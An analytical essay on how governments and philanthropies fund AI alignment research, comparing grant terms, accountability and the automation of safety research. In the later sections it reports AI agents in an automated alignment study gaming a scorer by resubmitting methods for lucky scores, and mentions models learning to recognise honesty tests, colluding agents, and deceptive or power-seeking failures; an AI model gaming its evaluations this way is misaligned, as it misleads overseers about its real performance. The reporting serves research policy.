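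Most of the 20 projects study subjects such as disinformation, wearable devices and safety in hazardous industries. A few are close to alignment. At Oxford, the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang are working on how AI systems should handle hard choices. Chang is known for arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. A system that gives every option a score can't represent this. The project is high-risk because the idea may be wrong, or impossible to build into a working system. It still got through three rounds of judging, so a long selection process doesn't always screen out unusual ideas.

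AISI called these awards seed grants, which suggests the best projects would get more money later, but it did not announce a follow-on scheme alongside them.

The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits in any country. It concentrates on security, including cyber-attacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, so only some of the work it funds counts as alignment research. UK AISI's published timetable totals eight to ten weeks, compared with NSF's target of six months. UK AISI assesses a short first application in two to four weeks, shortlisted teams spend about two weeks on a full one with an AISI adviser, and a decision follows within four weeks.

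Applicants also have to propose research that would not happen without the grant. This is a sensible requirement for public money, but applicants can easily claim to meet it and AISI can't easily check. Most of the people rejected for the NIH's Pioneer Award pursued their idea anyway, at least partly. A funder could get better evidence by asking unsuccessful applicants a year later whether they went ahead with the research.

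### Canada, Australia and the EU

Canada funds alignment research through a programme that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs for the country's AI Safety Institute. Two of its four Alignment Project grants went to Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, fellows of Amii, an AI institute in Alberta. Kong will test a statistical method for continuously correcting a model so that it does not learn to cheat at its tasks or drift from its original goal. Jiang will use statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events to estimate how often a language model fails in ways that ordinary testing misses.

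Each project gets $165,000 for a year, with an option to extend for another, plus specialised computing, according to Amii (2026). The option to extend is unusual, but it may not be available to every project. CIFAR's contribution is $1 million, and the first year of four projects costs $660,000. If the remaining $340,000 has to cover the extensions, it would pay for only two.

All four recipients hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, research posts that CIFAR funds separately, so a failed project does not threaten their jobs. The same approach would not protect newcomers, who don't hold chairs.

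Australia's AI safety institute has joined the Alignment Project. In the EU, alignment researchers can apply to the European Research Council, which funds work in any subject for up to five years. That is longer than NSF's safety grants, but applicants compete with strong researchers from their whole discipline, and reviewers judge them by their usual standards of good science.

### A joint call that rules out toy models

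In June 2026 ARIA joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org in a call worth up to $10 million, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). The call funds research on AI agents that belong to different owners and interact with each other. Such agents might collude or set off a chain of failures even if each behaves well alone. Technion's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists two-year grants of up to $300,000 and up to $1 million. The full $10 million would cover ten grants at the higher limit or about 33 at the lower one.

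The rules in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* exclude work on single AI systems, purely conceptual work and "toy systems". Game theory with a few players and a fixed list of moves does not qualify unless the applicants have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents with tools and memory. The funders have a good reason, since they think a lack of realistic test environments is holding the field back. But a toy model is often the quickest way to find out that an idea is wrong. A week spent on one could save a team a year of expensive simulation, and the rule makes that week harder to fund.

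The call is a good complement to the Alignment Project, which does fund pure theory. It would be a worse fit for a country with no other programme.

### The terms side by side

In the table, "not stated" means that the programme's public announcements leave the point open. Its contracts may settle it.

| Programme | Length | What it funds | Payment | Can plans change? | Renewal | Does it address failure? |
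|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Up to 3 or 4 years | Projects, up to $1.5m | NSF's general rules | NSF's general rules | No promise; call archived | Public report on outcomes, good or bad |
| AI Forge (US) | 12 months | Projects, one entry per university, up to $1.5m in first cycle | Set in each subcontract | Changes to the team need approval | New cycle about every six months | Not stated |
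| Alignment Project (UK-led) | 6 to 24 months, usually 12 | Projects, usually £50,000 to £1m | Monthly in arrears | Only with DSIT's written agreement, where DSIT pays | No promise; second round did not open | Formal review; possible partial refund |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | Not stated | Projects, £50,000 to £200,000 | Monthly in arrears | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Systemic Safety Grants (UK) | 12 months | Projects, up to £200,000 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
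| CIFAR grants (Canada) | 12 months | Projects led by chair holders, $165,000 | Not stated | Not stated | Option of a second year | Not stated |
| Safeguarded AI cyber call (UK) | About 14 months | Teams, £2.5m to £3.5m | Set in ARIA's contracts | Yes, every eight weeks, if ARIA agrees | Programme ends in late 2027 | Teams that miss a target can agree a new one |
| Multi-agent call (ARIA and others) | 2 years | Projects, up to $300,000 or $1m | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

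Grants now normally last one year. The only grants longer than two years came from NSF in 2023, before most governments had an AI safety institute, and the newest American programme offers the same maximum sum over a quarter of the time. Every programme funds projects or teams, and none funds a scientist to follow their own judgement for several years, as HHMI and the NIH's MIRA awards do. The Canadian arrangement comes closest, since it supports the person through a chair and their project through a grant.

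Few of the funders tell researchers what will happen if an idea fails. Most of the published rules are British and treat failure as a possible reason to stop funding. ARIA's cyber call is the clear exception.

None of these programmes appears to have published an evaluation, and for most of them it is too early. The Systemic Safety Grants and NSF's three-year projects should be the first to have enough results to judge. Cost is not a good reason to skip an evaluation, because Austria's science fund has commissioned a full evaluation of a €16 million programme. AISI could compare its Systemic Safety grantees with the 62 applicants who were shortlisted and then turned down. It could ask those applicants, and the 41 who narrowly missed an Alignment Project grant, whether they pursued their ideas anyway and what they found.

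## Who answers for public money spent on research that fails?

Grant terms that protect researchers when honest work fails also protect people who waste the money. Anyone who wants looser terms for alignment research has to explain how a funder would notice a team that did poor work or spent its grant on something else.

Results are little help in identifying weak projects in this field, because almost all projects fail. Suppose one project in ten is weak and never succeeds, while sound projects succeed 5% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the project was weak rises from 10% to only about 10.5%. If sound projects succeeded 80% of the time, the same failure would raise the chance to about 36%. A funder of long shots that forgives every failure will therefore pay for some weak work and rarely detect it.

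The funder needs evidence about the work itself, such as whether the team ran the experiments it planned and whether its code does what its report describes. If the funder punished teams for failing, about nine in ten of the punished teams would have done sound work.

Critics of loose terms can fairly add that funders have their own reasons to excuse failure. An official who calls a project weak admits to having chosen badly, and may be reluctant to criticize a team after a year of monthly conversations. Funders are also likely to excuse some researchers more readily than others. A panel may blame the idea when an eminent professor's project fails but blame the researcher when a newcomer's does. On most of Azoulay and Greenblatt's measures, the NIH's penalty for risky work was larger for first-time grant holders. Without a way to check honesty, a promise to forgive "honest failure" could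 easily become a privilege for insiders.

### Why alignment is harder to check

In a small field, few people qualified to judge a project are strangers to the team. Yoshua Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and his non-profit LawZero holds one of its grants. Nothing suggests that his seat on the board affected the award, and a board without people like Bengio would know less about the subject. But the public has to trust that such decisions are fair.

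Reviewers also disagree a lot. In the *TASTE* study, AI safety researchers who compared two proposals agreed on the better one only about half the time. Judging a finished project may be easier, because there is more to look at, but a judgment that the work was sound but the idea was wrong could still depend heavily on the reviewer.

Claimed successes need checking too. If a model scores well on an honesty test only because it has learned to recognise the test, a funder that trusts the score will renew the grant, and a developer might rely on the method. That mistake could do more harm than forgiving a weak project known to have failed.

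Alignment research can also make AI systems more capable. Energy Conserving Descent, the training method that Silverstein and Ganguli are testing, could be useful to any developer if it trains models well at scale. Training on human ratings, which researchers developed partly for safety, helped turn language models into chatbots companies could sell. A taxpayer might reasonably ask why the government is subsidising the industry whose risks it wants to reduce.

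This matters for how early a funder can commit its money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between improving its models, safety research and customers. Among the simple rules Gan tests, fixing the shares before anyone knows how well the safety research will work does little harm, unless that research also advances capabilities. The model is about a company's computing power, so it applies only loosely to grants, but it suggests that a funder making long commitments should examine most closely the projects whose results would also speed up AI development, and ask applicants how they would limit that effect.

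### Why officials prefer safe projects

In Britain, the most senior civil servant in each department is its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. The National Audit Office checks the accounts and investigates whether programmes were good value. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee then question the accounting officer in public. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and inspectors general inside the agencies do a similar job.

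None of these bodies forbids risky research. Auditors mostly check whether officials followed the rules, recorded their reasons and kept track of the money, and a failed project can pass all three checks. Politicians and journalists are harder to satisfy, because a single odd grant makes a good story. From 1975 to 1988, Senator William Proxmire gave a monthly Golden Fleece Award for wasteful spending, and the first went to the National Science Foundation for funding a study of why people fall in love. President Trump's August 2025 order on grants, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), likewise opens with examples chosen to annoy taxpayers, including drag shows in Ecuador.

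Officials run a small risk of public blame when they fund a long shot and almost none when they reject it. The NIH's refusals to fund Katalin Karikó became embarrassing only decades later, and the public never learned the names of the people responsible. Grant terms can protect researchers from the consequences of failure, but officials without such protection will still choose safe projects.

### ARIA's exemptions

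Parliament tried to relieve this pressure when it created ARIA. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 allows the agency to give particular weight to the benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure. The Act also exempts ARIA from normal public procurement rules and from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to request a public body's records.

The first exemption is very unusual. The few other bodies that the law excludes by name include the Queen and MI5, according to *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022) by mySociety, a charity that campaigns for open government. Ministers wanted a small agency to work quickly, without the burden of answering requests. One of them, Lord Callanan, called the Freedom of Information Act a "truly malign piece of legislation", according to Hasan's *FOI under attack*.

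Opponents of the exemption had the better argument. The Campaign for Freedom of Information pointed out in a statement republished by Statewatch that the Freedom of Information Act already protects commercial secrets and research interests, so ARIA could have refused the most damaging requests. The News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption* reports that Viscount Stansgate told the House of Lords the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, strongly wanted it to cover ARIA. Unlock Democracy's *Freedom of Information, but only if no questions are asked* notes that DARPA, ARIA's model, has to answer requests under American law even though it works on national security. DARPA still backs risky projects despite this requirement.

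The department behind the bill also tried to keep its reasons for the exemption secret. The news site openDemocracy asked for them, and the Information Commissioner ruled that the department could not withhold the evidence behind the exemption, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022). Experts said in openDemocracy's *Revealed* that the documents "confirm how weak the government's case is". Parliament had passed the Act before the ruling.

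ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law limited what applicants could find out when it cancelled its £18 million competition. David Dalrymple published a franker account of the decision than most departments would have offered, but applicants had no right to see the assessors' notes or to check whether ARIA had favoured anyone in earlier rounds. By comparison, AISI's Alignment Project funded sixty uncertain projects even though AISI is part of a government department and has to answer freedom of information requests.

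ARIA's exemption from procurement rules is easier to defend. Ordinary procurement works best when the buyer can specify in advance what it wants, but ARIA's cyber teams agree a new target every eight weeks. The risk is favouritism, since a programme director with broad discretion can repeatedly choose people they already know.

The National Audit Office still audits ARIA's accounts, and ARIA has to send Parliament an annual report. Select committees can question its leaders, and ministers can dissolve the agency after ten years. Journalists can also request records that a department or a publicly funded university holds about an ARIA project. These checks are reasonably good at showing whether the agency as a whole is doing its job, but poor at showing why one team won and another lost. ARIA could fill much of that gap by publishing a short reason for every award, along with any link between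 the director and the winners.

### Washington makes grants easier to end

While Parliament gave ARIA more freedom from scrutiny, the American order of August 2025 gives political appointees more control over grants. A senior appointee at each agency must review discretionary grants before they are issued, and appointees must review existing awards every year for consistency with the agency's priorities and for "substantial progress". Peer review may continue, but only as advice, and appointees may not routinely defer to it. Awards must include clear benchmarks for success. Agencies must also set up a way to hold the officials who chose the grants accountable, which gives those officials more reason to choose safe projects.

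Parts of the order would help exploration. Under the order, agencies should fund a broad range of recipients instead of the same few, support both research with quick results and research that might lead to breakthroughs later, and put rigour before an institution's prestige. But another part makes it harder to rely on the longer-term funding.

Under the order, agencies must, with some exceptions, write into their discretionary grants the right to end them for convenience, which means without any fault by the recipient, including when a grant no longer matches the agency's priorities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, federal rules already contained a similar clause. *Grant Slam* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the order as a concession that most existing agreements did not allow agencies to end grants for these reasons. Agencies must also change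 existing grants, as far as the law allows. Where practicable, they must approve each withdrawal of money after the recipient has justified it in writing.

In Manso's two-period example, trying the new method lowers expected successes by 0.1 in the first year and raises them by 0.12 in the second. If the grant might end after one year for political reasons, the researcher should explore only if the chance of getting the second year is at least 83%. Under a three-year plan the gain comes twice, so a chance of about 54% of surviving each review is enough. Long grants therefore keep some of their value even when a funder might break its promise.

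Reviewing projects for "substantial progress" is more damaging, because an explorer is more likely to have had a bad first year. In the same two-year example, suppose the agency never stops a project that succeeded in its first year but sometimes stops one that failed. If a failed project has more than a 40% chance of being stopped, the researcher does better with the established method.

Nobody has yet measured how researchers have responded to the order. The longest of NSF's 2023 safety projects have already outlasted one administration, and their teams have much more to lose than a team on a one-year AI Forge award. If agencies use the new powers freely, researchers will probably ask for short projects even when longer ones are available.

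The order's supporters can reply that elected governments should be able to change what they pay for, and that a grant is not an entitlement. That is a good argument for changing the next call for proposals, but a weaker one for ending existing grants, because stopping a project midway wastes most of the money already spent on it. An agency could keep the power to change its priorities and still fund existing grants to completion, except where it finds misconduct or real danger.

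### Company money in a public fund

About a fifth of the Alignment Project's money comes from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Much of the outside support therefore comes from companies that gain or lose when researchers publish findings about AI models.

OpenAI says its funding does not influence which projects are selected, and there is no evidence that it does. The money seems to have been useful. Without it, at an average of £450,000 a grant, the Project would have paid for about 48 projects instead of 60.

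But partners can score full applications, so the safeguard depends partly on each company's restraint. AISI also tests the models of the companies that give it money. Their contribution, a fifth of one grant fund, is probably too small to make those tests more lenient, but the public can't see whether it does.

Companies can also influence research without choosing projects. A researcher who hopes for a job at OpenAI, or for access to its unreleased models, has a reason to avoid questions that might embarrass the company, whoever pays for the grant. Officials who hope a company will contribute again have a similar reason for caution when they choose topics for the next call. The selection records would not show either kind of caution.

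AISI could easily reduce the risk by taking company money only as a general contribution, barring donors from scoring applications, and publishing who paid for each grant. Companies could also pledge several years' money at the start, so that no one could suspect them of withdrawing it after an awkward result. If a company refused these terms, that would be some evidence that it wanted influence over the research.

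### Judging the whole portfolio

A funder that expects most projects to fail should answer for their combined results. The alternative is to judge it by single failures, as happened to the US energy department after it guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt in 2011. Congress held hearings, and the company's name became shorthand for government waste. It is less well known that the department's loan office also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it nine years early, and that by late 2014 the office had collected slightly more in interest than it had lost on bad loans.

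Research results are harder to add up than loans, and counting breakthroughs would not work as well for alignment. Suppose a good funder's sixty projects each have an independent 3% chance of success and a bad funder's each have a 1% chance. The good funder will have no successes about 16% of the time, and the bad one about 55% of the time. If a parliamentary committee initially thinks a funder is equally likely to be good or bad, a round with no successes should make it about 77% sure that the funder is bad. That would justify a closer look at the fund, but not closing it.

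A funder can prepare politicians for failed projects by publishing how many it expects to succeed before it makes the awards. AISI could have announced that it expected one or two of sixty projects to produce a lasting method, with a real chance that none would. A committee could then ask better questions, such as whether the projects ended with clear answers and whether they rested on different assumptions, and it should also be worried by a very high success rate.

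### Checking the work without punishing the result

Individual teams still need some scrutiny. The best-known example is HHMI's lenient first review followed by a stricter second one, though the effect of this review structure on its own is unknown. For alignment, reviewers could at first check only that the team did the work and kept good records. At the second review, they could check whether the method still works on newer models and whether anyone else uses it.

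A first review of good records is much more informative than a project's result. In the earlier example, one project in ten is weak. Suppose an independent reader of the code and experiment logs flags 80% of the weak projects and 10% of the sound ones. A flagged project then has about a 47% chance of being weak. More than half of the flagged projects would still be sound, so a flag should lead to a second reading and a chance for the team to reply before any demand for repayment. The funder could read the records of a random selection of projects, including some successful ones, so that a team would not attract suspicion merely by failing.

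Publishing failures also lets outsiders check the funder. Ordinary publication in psychology leaves many failures out. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, which would explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

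A rule that researchers must publish has little effect if nobody enforces it. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that sponsors had done so on time for only 41% of the trials due, and the regulator had not fined anyone. An alignment funder can enforce its rule more easily, by holding back a small final payment until the report is public. Holding back 5% of a £450,000 grant, or £22,500, would be enough to get a report written without threatening a small organisation's survival. Results that would mainly help developers build more capable systems may need to be reported confidentially to the funder instead.

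### Evaluators and conflicts of interest

Someone other than the people who chose the projects should evaluate the programme. Governments have neglected this kind of evaluation across science in general. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* says that funders can't answer basic questions about what research spending produces, over what period and compared with what alternative, and so lack the tools to defend their budgets. Economists have estimated the returns to research since the 1950s, but mostly for whole fields or economies, which doesn't help an official who has to defend one programme.

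One percent of the Alignment Project's budget would provide £270,000 for an evaluation. The evaluators would learn most if AISI appointed them before the first grants began and gave them its scores, the rejected applications and its reasons for ending any project early. Independent evaluators are harder to find in a small field, because many qualified people will want a grant from the same fund one day. Recruiting some evaluators from economics or the history of science would help.

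Excluding reviewers who are close to an applicant's work would reduce conflicts of interest, but the evidence suggests that it could also lower the quality of the funded research. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied NIH panels and found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area, and that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. The loss of quality could be greater in alignment, where few outsiders can follow the details, although the bias could be greater too.

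A sensible rule would let a reviewer with a close link to an applicant explain the proposal's strengths and answer questions, but not score it or be present for the decision. AISI already does something like this by keeping the research sponsors off its final panel. It could extend the rule to its advisory board members and publish which of them had an interest in which awards.

### How can a treasury justify expected losses?

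A finance ministry may accept that failures are normal and still object that nobody can estimate what alignment research will achieve. Break-even analysis is designed for this problem. The analyst works out how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, then considers whether that is plausible. RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied this reasoning to ways of preventing and responding to AI risks in a report published in October 2025. In March 2026 RAND examined whether a major national investment in AI trustworthiness research could be justified under a range of assumptions about risks, benefits and costs, according to a summary on the public discussion site Society Speaks, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026).

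As a simplified example of the method, suppose a government spends $10 billion on a programme. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life saved at around $10 million, as American policymakers do. At that value, the programme breaks even if it saves 1,000 lives on average. In a population of about 340 million Americans, that would reduce each person's risk of death by about three in a million.

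The table shows how much of the danger a successful programme would have to remove, depending on the chance that AI kills any given American and the chance that the programme achieves anything.

| Chance that AI kills a given American | Programme succeeds 50% of the time | Programme succeeds 10% of the time | Programme succeeds 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% of the risk | 0.3% | 3% |
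| 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 6% | 29% | Cannot break even |

If the risk is 1%, the programme is worth its cost even with a 99% chance of achieving nothing, provided that success would remove 3% of the risk. If the risk is a hundred times smaller, the programme is not worth its cost even if success would remove the risk entirely. A treasury and an alignment funder therefore disagree mostly about the size of the risk, and much less about how many projects fail.

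Jones's own conclusions are bolder. In most of the paper's scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from advanced AI, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States that would be around $300 billion a year, thirty times the programme in the table. During the Covid pandemic, the country in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and Jones notes that many experts put the risk from advanced AI over the next decade at least that high.

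These sums depend on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody knows. In Gan's model, giving safety research more computing power early, and customers less, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 25% to 14%, far more than the table requires in most cases. But the model assumes that safety research builds knowledge that makes AI safer, which a sceptical treasury doubts.

Breaking even is also a low standard. A health ministry can often save a life for much less than $10 million, so a treasury with a fixed budget might reasonably expect more than that from alignment research. The treasury should count only the benefit that public money adds to the billion dollars or more a year that donors already give. The calculation can justify the size of a budget, but the funder still has to show that it spent the money well, because almost any programme, even a wasteful one, will look worthwhile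 if the disaster is large enough.

Alignment researchers benefit from high estimates of AI risk and AI companies from low ones, so a treasury needs an estimate from someone else. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers would have little past experience to draw on, and they would price only the losses they might have to pay, which leaves out much of what people fear. Even so, their estimates would give officials a starting point that neither the researchers nor the companies had chosen.

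## Is there time for patient funding while AI advances this fast?

HHMI's scientists took four to five years to outperform their peers, but a year of AI progress led ARIA to abandon an £18 million competition. A funder that signs a five-year alignment grant today may be paying to study systems that nobody will use by the time the grant ends. If it signs only one-year grants, though, it will miss ideas that take longer to work out.

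Whether there is time for patient funding depends on when very powerful AI arrives. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, told Reed (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, in roughly two to three years. He also thinks it could take 10 to 20 years, and hopes it will. A five-year grant would end too late in the first case but in plenty of time in the second.

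### Why hurry?

Alignment results can go out of date, and the sooner they do, the more sense it makes to play safe. In Manso's model, a researcher with five periods ahead should try a risky approach even if its chance of succeeding on the first try is as low as 0.23, but a researcher with only two periods ahead should require at least 0.385.

But a period is the time one experiment takes, so if AI tools cut that time from a year to a month, two years would contain 24 periods instead of two. Fast AI progress therefore discourages exploration mainly in work that AI tools can't speed up.

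The people who would use the results also have to make decisions soon. Irving points out that a developer whose training run produces a weak model will notice and try again, whereas a serious alignment failure may be irreversible. Research finished after a company has trained a seriously misaligned system is too late to prevent that failure.

Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. It has cut its own delays, and a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the official who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety. The Alignment Project took about seven months from opening to awards, which is nearly 30% of the time before a deadline two years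 away. Governments could probably save more time by deciding faster than by shortening their grants.

Even so, Coefficient Giving does not favour one-year grants. It recently backed Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, with more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three. Its urgency has led it to give bigger grants to both established teams and new organisations.

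### Why wait?

Companies in a hurry neglect some questions. Resolution, the non-profit that Irving co-founded in June 2026, believes that most safety research at AI labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. It says that researchers who join a lab to try something different find it hard to avoid being drawn into urgent work. Resolution raises money for the alternative, so it has an interest in this view, but OpenAI also wants to support conceptual work outside the labs.

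Experiments are also limited, however many researchers run, because all the models they can test today are still weaker than people in important ways. Irving expects behaviour to change when models outgrow their supervisors. He remembers training a DeepMind model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. That good behaviour didn't carry over when the team taught it to write poetry, and it readily wrote horrible racist poems.

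A theory of why behaviour carries over could stay useful longer than a test of any one model. It could become outdated if developers changed how they train models, but they change their training methods less often than they release new models.

### More bets at once

A funder short of time can run projects side by side instead of one after another, but then teams can't learn from earlier failures. Suppose a team tries five approaches over five years, and learning from each failure raises its chance of success from 20% on the first attempt to 25%, 30%, 35% and finally 40%. Its chance of at least one success is about 84%. Five teams working for one year, each with a 20% chance, have a 67% chance of at least one success. It would take eight teams to reach 83%, so getting about the same odds in a fifth of the time costs about 60% more.

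That may be worth it if time is short, but it needs eight capable teams instead of one, and Coefficient Giving already sees more promising projects than people to do them. Parallel teams also need to share ideas. Resolution's founders note that if separate organisations do this every six months and superintelligence is a few years off, there will be very few rounds of exchange.

### More computing power instead of more years

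Computing power is easier to increase than the number of researchers. In October 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, pledged $250 million worth of computing power to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) reports that the company will provide $50 million worth a year for five years. Most will go to the wider research community, and the rest to Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD (led by Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London).

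Nvidia's pledge is worth more each year than the whole Alignment Project, and it lasts longer than any grant governments now offer for alignment. But Nvidia is offering computing capacity, not grant payments, and has yet to settle which British cloud companies will supply it or on what terms, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

At an illustrative price of $2.50 per hour for a good chip, $50 million buys 20 million hours, or nearly 2,300 chips running all year. That would greatly expand what an academic group can do with AI agents, because some failures appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers need many long runs to see them. Money for chips would help theorists much less, and it wouldn't cover salaries, so a team on a one-year contract would still have to finish in a year.

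Public funders could therefore add to the Nvidia pledge by offering several years of salary to people who win computing time. They should also make sure that someone other than Nvidia decides who gets the time, since the company sells the hardware the agents run on.

### Letting AI agents do the research

A third way to save time is to hand some of the research to AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the most direct test so far, in which AI agents tried to train a small open model out of each of ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information.

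For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier research, wrote up a method and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. Each test measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one the method closed, and the combined score was zero if the method failed to improve on any one test. The program also disqualified methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

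In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods reduced all ten alignment failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

The comparison with humans is uneven. The 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to write down an idea, but they never saw a result and could not revise. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures for which people proposed one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. The result shows that repeated trial and error by agents outperforms a single careful but untested idea from a researcher, at about $4 an hour for an agent compared with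 $150 for a researcher.

The agents did little exploring. On flattery, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique, and on power-seeking 95% belonged to one family. A funder that paid for a hundred such runs could end up with a hundred versions of the same idea. Requiring novelty had mixed results. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the resulting method did much better than the usual one on power-seeking but worse on flattery in a separate behavioural audit.

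A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 as a success.

In an early trial on a much larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audit covered only those ten failures, and nobody has tested whether such gains survive further training on other tasks.

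### Why harder questions may not yield

Somebody had already built a good test for each of the ten failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, argues that much of alignment research lacks such tests. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. The dangerous cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is reliably wrong, because training an AI on that judgement teaches it the same mistakes.

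One such task is judging how far test results apply to powerful models. Researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests on weaker models.

Another is combining evidence from several studies. Suppose five studies all find a model safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a real problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If all five share a flawed assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Studies by copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

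Human researchers make these errors too, and in most sciences later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and relativity led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, researchers might discover their mistake by releasing a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in human research, because training a model to win human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing the undetected errors in human and AI alignment research. The prediction matters for grants because Bowkis and colleagues liken human researchers in the later stages of automation to a funding body judging the results of a grant. Officials already find it hard to judge those results when people write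 the reports.

Chen and colleagues sensibly suggest that people choose or build the tests and agents search for methods that pass them. For a public funder, this makes a good new test unusually valuable. If a team spent three years learning to measure a failure that nobody can measure today, agents could then start on fixes within days. Patient funding would be needed mainly for developing tests, since the search for fixes would be fast.

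### Can AI choose the experiments?

Automation would save far more time if AI models could also decide what to try. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight research tasks such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI system wrote the code in every run. Each run had 40 hours on a single chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the model with the best expert attempt on each task.

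Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts at reaching the weaker of the two final scores, its own or the expert's, and cost about a thirtieth as much. The plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37 times, so its lead might be slight. Because each run does one experiment at a time, this efficiency saves calendar time. Extra chips allow more experiments in each round, but they don't let a researcher learn from one experiment before designing the next.

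The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only about every 15 months in both periods. Models' speed at reaching a good answer is improving much faster than their ability to find a better one.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check, so their results apply least to fuzzy questions. There is also some evidence that models are weak on those questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from papers available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. This measure penalises good ideas that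 no human has had yet, so it may understate what the models can do.

Jaffe and Sherburn also substituted their trend into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it extrapolates from less than a year of rapid improvement on eight tasks. Still, a two-year grant that starts in early 2027 would end after the revised date.

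### Resolution's bet on theory and automation

Resolution is trying to give research questions time while moving quickly on everything else. Its founders include Irving and two other researchers from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, as well as staff of Timaeus, a non-profit that uses pure mathematics to study how neural networks learn. The three researchers' departure from AISI may be one reason it has not opened a second round, though AISI has not given a reason.

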